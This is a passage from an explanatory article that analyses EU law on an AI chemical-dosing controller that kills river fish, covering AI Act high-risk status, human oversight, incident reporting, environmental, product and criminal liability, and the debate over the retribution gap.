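The company needed a permit to discharge into the river, and it had to keep to the permit's limits whether a person or an AI system set the dose. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, may add other duties for the developer (the "provider") and the water company (the "deployer"), though most of these apply only to "high-risk" systems.

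A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret "safety component" narrowly. Water supply includes waste water treatment, but the system must directly protect the infrastructure against dangers that would injure people or damage property. Tools that only improve performance or reduce costs don't count. A pressure sensor in a drinking water network would be high-risk, as would a program that predicts sewer overflows affecting drinking water, but a program that forecasts electricity demand would not.

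The dosing controller probably falls outside the list too, because the company bought it to meet a phosphorus limit with less chemical, though this is arguable. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), software used only to optimise performance isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The definition of a safety component covers dangers to people and property, which includes the farm's trout but not wild fish, since they usually belong to nobody. The argument for calling the controller high-risk is therefore stronger if a fish farm or drinking water intake is downstream than if the river runs through a nature reserve.

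The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes that the draft also requires the operator to be a "critical entity", meaning one that its government has designated as essential under a separate directive. The rules would not cover the same controller at an undesignated company. This condition makes sense for protecting the public's water supply, but a small sewage works on a small stream may do more harm to fish because there is less water to dilute a faulty discharge.

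### What human oversight would involve

If the controller did count as high-risk, Article 14 of the AI Act would require the developer to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. It doesn't require a human in the loop for every dose. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
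- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the water company would have to assign human oversight of the controller to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would also have to monitor the controller and keep its logs for at least six months.

The operator in the example had little chance of meeting these expectations. She could see the dose but had nothing to compare it with, and she had three other works to watch. A stop button might not have helped much, because sewage keeps arriving when the software is off. The developer would need to provide a safe fallback, such as a fixed dose, and the company would need to train her to use it.

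Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, resembles meaningful human control, but its stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It covers the environment only indirectly, because Article 1 includes environmental protection among the rights the Act is meant to protect. A developer could plausibly design good warnings about danger to workers while giving little thought to harm to fish.

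Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that a required human review often serves as a "liability shield" for the organisation and turns the operator into a moral crumple zone. They say that real oversight requires information about why the system proposes an action, enough time to assess it, and a built-in way to refuse it. The night operator had none of these. However, her presence would do little to protect the company in a dispute about repairing the river, because the main rule on repair doesn't depend on whether anyone was careless.

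### Reporting an environmental incident

The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, an incident is serious if it leads to serious harm to property or the environment, death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

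The Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the guidance refers to existing EU directives to decide when environmental harm is serious, and those directives presume irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems. A fish kill might not qualify if the river recovers by the next summer, but would probably qualify if it wiped out a local strain of trout.

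For a serious incident of this kind, the developer would have to report as soon as it established that its controller had probably caused the harm, and at most 15 days after it or the water company became aware of the incident. It would then have to investigate, and it would have to tell the authorities before altering the controller in a way that might affect a later inquiry into the causes. This notice could be very useful, since a well-meant software update can destroy evidence.

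Under the EU AI Act, a developer has to report environmental harm only if its system was already classed as high-risk, and systems usually qualify because they could hurt people or damage property. Killing every fish in a river doesn't make a system high-risk. If a dosing controller that does this is just an optimisation tool, its developer has no duty under the Act to report the dead fish.

### The postponement

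Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The July amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that the dates moved because technical standards and national supervision arrangements were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates don't depend on when the standards are ready.

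The date of the accident therefore matters less than the date the product went on sale. The new rules generally exempt systems already in use unless their design changes significantly. According to the law firm Cooley, the exemption applies by type and model, so if the developer lawfully sold one controller before December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without the new duties. The controller installed in January 2028 could be exempt for this reason alone. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but it isn't obvious whether a city-owned water company would count as a public authority.

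The duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems has formally applied since August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the postponement is limited to Chapter III of the Act, and the reporting duty is in a different chapter. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in Chapter III, so until they apply there are presumably no high-risk systems to report on.

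### Conservation robots, quotas and permits

Most of the systems that environmental agencies use seem to fall outside the high-risk list, as the table shows for systems used in Europe.

| Use of AI | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras guarding a power station's perimeter | Yes, if the operator is a critical entity | They protect the infrastructure |
| Cameras that stop a turbine for an eagle | Probably not | They protect birds, not people or property |
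| A robot's software for recognising pests | Usually not | A mistake kills the wrong animal |
| A program that sets fishing quotas | No | Fisheries aren't on the list |
| A tool that assesses environmental permits | Probably not | Permits aren't on the list |

If the robot squirts poison, the software that tells a cat from a fox may also have to tell a cat from a child, and software that protects a child could well be a safety component. But Cooley explains that, since the July amendment, most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. The requirements for such a robot will come through the EU's Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission has to add rules on AI. Those rules will also concern health and safety.

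One recital of the amendment, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, discusses bias in AI systems that are not high-risk and gives as an example tools that assess applications for public permits or licences. The legislators apparently assumed that such tools are often not high-risk.

The Commission can add new uses to the list, but only within the areas already there, which include education, employment and policing. Adding environmental management would take a new law. Until then, if a government let AI draft its decision on a mine, none of the Act's rules on oversight or incidents would apply, and officials' public accountability would depend on ordinary administrative law.

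### Who must repair the river

The Environmental Liability Directive of 2004 requires the "operator" of an activity, meaning whoever runs or controls it, to prevent and repair environmental damage. The directive is not specific to AI, which is an advantage here because a water company that uses an AI system cannot pass responsibility for damage to a river on to the system's developer.

The directive has two kinds of liability:

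- Liability without fault applies to a list of risky activities, including waste management and discharges that need a water permit. The operator must repair damage to protected species and habitats, water or land, however careful it was.
- Fault-based liability applies to all other occupational activities. The operator has to repair damage only if it was at fault or negligent, and only damage to protected species and natural habitats.

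The sewage works is in the first group, so nobody has to determine whether the controller's behaviour was foreseeable. A wind farm is in the second group, so if its cameras failed to stop a turbine for golden eagles, an agency would have to show that the company had been careless, for instance by relying on an effectiveness figure that other scientists had already disputed. The agency would also have to show that the deaths significantly affected the species' conservation status, and the death of a single eagle rarely has that effect.

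The fish kill similarly counts as water damage only if it significantly harms the ecological, chemical or quantitative condition of the water. Agencies assess a river's ecological condition partly by its fish, so killing nearly all of them along six kilometres has a good chance of qualifying. A smaller spill might not qualify, and then the directive would not protect the fish.

A company doesn't have to pay if it proves that a third party caused the damage despite appropriate safety measures, or that the company was following a compulsory order from a public authority. Member states may also excuse a company that wasn't at fault if its permit expressly allowed the discharge, or if scientific knowledge at the time gave no reason to think the activity was likely to do harm. The law doesn't cover damage caused by war or exceptional natural events.

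None of these defences helps the water company much. It might call the developer a third party, but it chose the controller and connected it to the pumps, and it would struggle to show that its safety measures were appropriate when nothing shut the outlet as the water turned acid. It would have a much better case if a hacker had sabotaged a well-protected controller. The permit didn't allow acid water. The scientific defence concerns what people knew about the activity and its emissions, and acid is well known to kill fish. It wouldn't matter that a learning system had made the water acid in an unexpected way.

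Repair means more than stopping the pollution. The company must return the river to the condition it would have been in without the accident, or improve another site if that is impossible. It must also make up for the losses in the meantime. Suppose that the fish come back at a steady rate over four years. The average loss over that time is half of the stock, so the total is:

6 km × 4 years × 0.5 = 12 kilometre-years of fish

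If the company restores spawning gravel on another six kilometres and raises fish numbers there by 20%, it gains 1.2 kilometre-years each year. It would have to maintain the gravel for ten years to make up the loss, or somewhat longer if the agency gives less weight to later gains.

Wildlife can't bring legal claims, so the directive also lets environmental groups and people affected by the damage ask the authority to act and challenge its response in court. In *Folk* (2017), a case about fish deaths below an Austrian hydroelectric plant, the EU's Court of Justice held that national law can't exclude all holders of fishing rights from using this process. An angling club that holds the rights to a damaged river could therefore ask the authority to make the company repair the damage.

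### Who must compensate people

The Environmental Liability Directive gives private parties no right to compensation, and the spending on spawning gravel doesn't reimburse the fish farm. The family, the club and the farm's owners have to seek compensation by other means.

The revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, may help with some losses. It covers products placed on the market after that date and expressly includes software. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it was defective. A controller that relies on one dirty sensor for six hours, without checking whether the reading is plausible, may well be less safe than people are entitled to expect.

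A court can presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity would make it excessively difficult to prove. The court can also order the developer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the developer refuses.

Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* points out that an organisation with a legal duty to explain an AI decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Its records may show the system's inputs and outputs, but not which version was running or what its thresholds were. A family whose carp had died would have even less evidence.

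The developer can still avoid liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. Countries may remove this defence in some circumstances. The developer also can't avoid liability on the grounds that a later software update introduced the defect, if it controlled the update.

The bigger limitation is the kind of damage that the Product Liability Directive covers. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and certain losses of data. The family can claim for its carp, but the fish farm can't claim for its trout, because they were business property, and nobody can claim for the wild fish. The directive now counts software as a product, but it doesn't cover damage that software does to nature itself.

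| Loss | Main route to repair or payment | Who pays | Is fault needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The river and its wild fish | Environmental Liability Directive | Water company | No |
| The family's carp | Product Liability Directive | Developer | No, but the controller must be defective |
| The farm's trout | National law | Water company, perhaps the developer | Depends on the country |
| The club's refunds | National law, if at all | Water company, perhaps the developer | Depends on the country |

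Germany's water law, for example, makes anyone who puts harmful substances into a river liable for the resulting damage without proof of fault. In a country without such a rule, the farm would have to show that the company or the developer was careless and that this caused the loss. The AI controller makes causation harder to prove, because the farm has to connect a developer's decision with a dose that the software set months later.

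### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made that connection easier. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Medsker and Virmani describe the withdrawal and the postponed duties as a regulatory retreat at a time when companies are using AI more.

The proposal would still have required fault, but its main rule would have allowed a court to presume that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. If the farm proved that the developer had breached a duty to test the controller with dirty sensors, and this failure was reasonably likely to have influenced the dose, the court would have presumed that it did. The developer would then have had to prove otherwise. The farm would still have had to show that the acid killed the trout.

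The proposal would also have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If the dosing controller isn't high-risk, the disclosure rule wouldn't have helped the farm, and the court would have applied the presumption only if it thought the causal link excessively difficult to prove. The farm therefore probably lost less from the directive's withdrawal by the Commission than the word "vacuum" suggests.

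The proposal would have done little for the wild fish, because it left national law to decide which kinds of damage count, and most private law compensates people for their own losses. French law is an exception. Since 2016 its civil code has allowed public bodies and established environmental associations to sue for ecological harm itself, and the presumption might have helped them in claims against a developer.

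### Who can be punished

Polluting the river may also be a crime. An EU directive on environmental crime, adopted in 2024, requires most member states to criminalise unlawful discharges that cause substantial damage to water or an ecosystem, if the offender acted intentionally or with serious negligence. Companies can be guilty too, if someone in a leading position committed the offence for the company's benefit or made it possible through poor supervision. For the more serious offences, the maximum fine for a company must be at least 5% of its worldwide turnover or 40 million euros. If the controller were high-risk, the AI Act would add fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover for breaching the Act's duties.

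Suppose the operations manager knew that controllers of the same model had nearly caused this accident at two other works, but refused to spend 20,000 euros on an independent acidity alarm that closes the outlet. A prosecutor could make a good case for serious negligence. Suppose instead that the company had installed the alarm, tested it every month and had no warning of trouble, and that the alarm failed on the same night as the sensor. The company would still have to repair the river, but perhaps nobody could be convicted.

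John Danaher discusses this second situation in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). He accepts that liability without fault can secure compensation, but he is concerned with deserved punishment. He argues that when someone causes harm, people want to find and punish a culprit, and many philosophers think they are right to. People will still look for culprits as robots cause more of the harm, but a robot isn't a fitting object of punishment, and its makers and users often won't have had the state of mind that would make them deserve it. The "retribution gap" is this mismatch between the demand for punishment and the lack of anyone who deserves it.

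Danaher thinks this could lead people to scapegoat those who happened to be nearby, or to lose confidence in the law. The night operator would be an obvious scapegoat. Experiments by Gabriel Lima and colleagues on punishing machines support the psychological part of his argument.

### Replies to the retribution gap

In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020), Steven Kraaijeveld questions whether the demand for punishment should be met when a robot has done harm and no one is clearly to blame. He argues that the intuitions behind this demand are unreliable, so they can't justify punishing anyone in such cases. He thinks people should learn to control these intuitions, much as they can try to control an unwanted prejudice. Danaher sees an opportunity here for those who want criminal law to rely less on retribution.

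Kraaijeveld's reply works well for the version in which the alarm failed. If everyone took proper care, an angry angler has been unlucky, and the law shouldn't punish somebody for his sake. The reply is less persuasive as a general attack on retribution, because many people would still want to punish a manager who ignored two near misses. That version has no retribution gap, since the manager may deserve punishment for the risk he took. How often a true gap occurs therefore depends on how often companies take proper care, and an investigator has to find out whether a company did so before accepting that nobody is to blame.

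Environmental harm also raises nearly the opposite worry. Danaher assumes that people will look for someone to punish. They probably will if thousands of trout die, but if the controller slightly overdosed the river for ten years and the mayflies slowly disappeared, there might be no public anger. The company could then avoid repairing the river as well as being punished, because nobody would have recorded the river's earlier condition.

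### Is repair without blame enough?

For the river, repair matters more than punishment. A manager's conviction doesn't bring back any trout, and proving his guilt could take years. Liability without fault also gives a company a reason to be careful, but only if it expects to pay. Suppose that without the 20,000-euro alarm there is a 10% chance of an accident that costs 400,000 euros to repair:

Expected cost with certain detection = 0.10 × 400,000 = 40,000 euros

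The alarm is worth buying. But if the authorities trace only one in four such accidents to the company responsible:

Expected cost with 25% detection = 0.10 × 0.25 × 400,000 = 10,000 euros

A company that cared only about money would now do without the alarm. A fine of 1.2 million euros on top of the repair would bring the expected cost back to 40,000 euros. Such a fine is meant to deter, so it doesn't depend on anyone deserving to suffer, and regulators could impose it even where there is a retribution gap. But fines can backfire. In a study of Israeli day-care centres published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that more parents came late after the centres introduced a fine for lateness, perhaps because they saw it as a price. A water company might likewise come to see a fine as the price of killing fish, particularly if its customers pay the bill.

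Repair is not enough if the river held the last population of a species, because adding gravel to another river can't replace that population. Only prevention would help, but the AI Act's oversight rules mostly don't cover systems that endanger only wildlife.

An agency can also make a company repair a river without finding out why the fish died, even though the developer may have sold the same controller to 50 other works, each with a sensor that could get dirty. An angler who asks what happened can't rely on the AI Act for an answer either, because its right to an explanation excludes AI used in critical infrastructure. The agency could deal with both problems by keeping the case open until the company and the developer have published the cause of the accident and warned everyone else who uses the controller.
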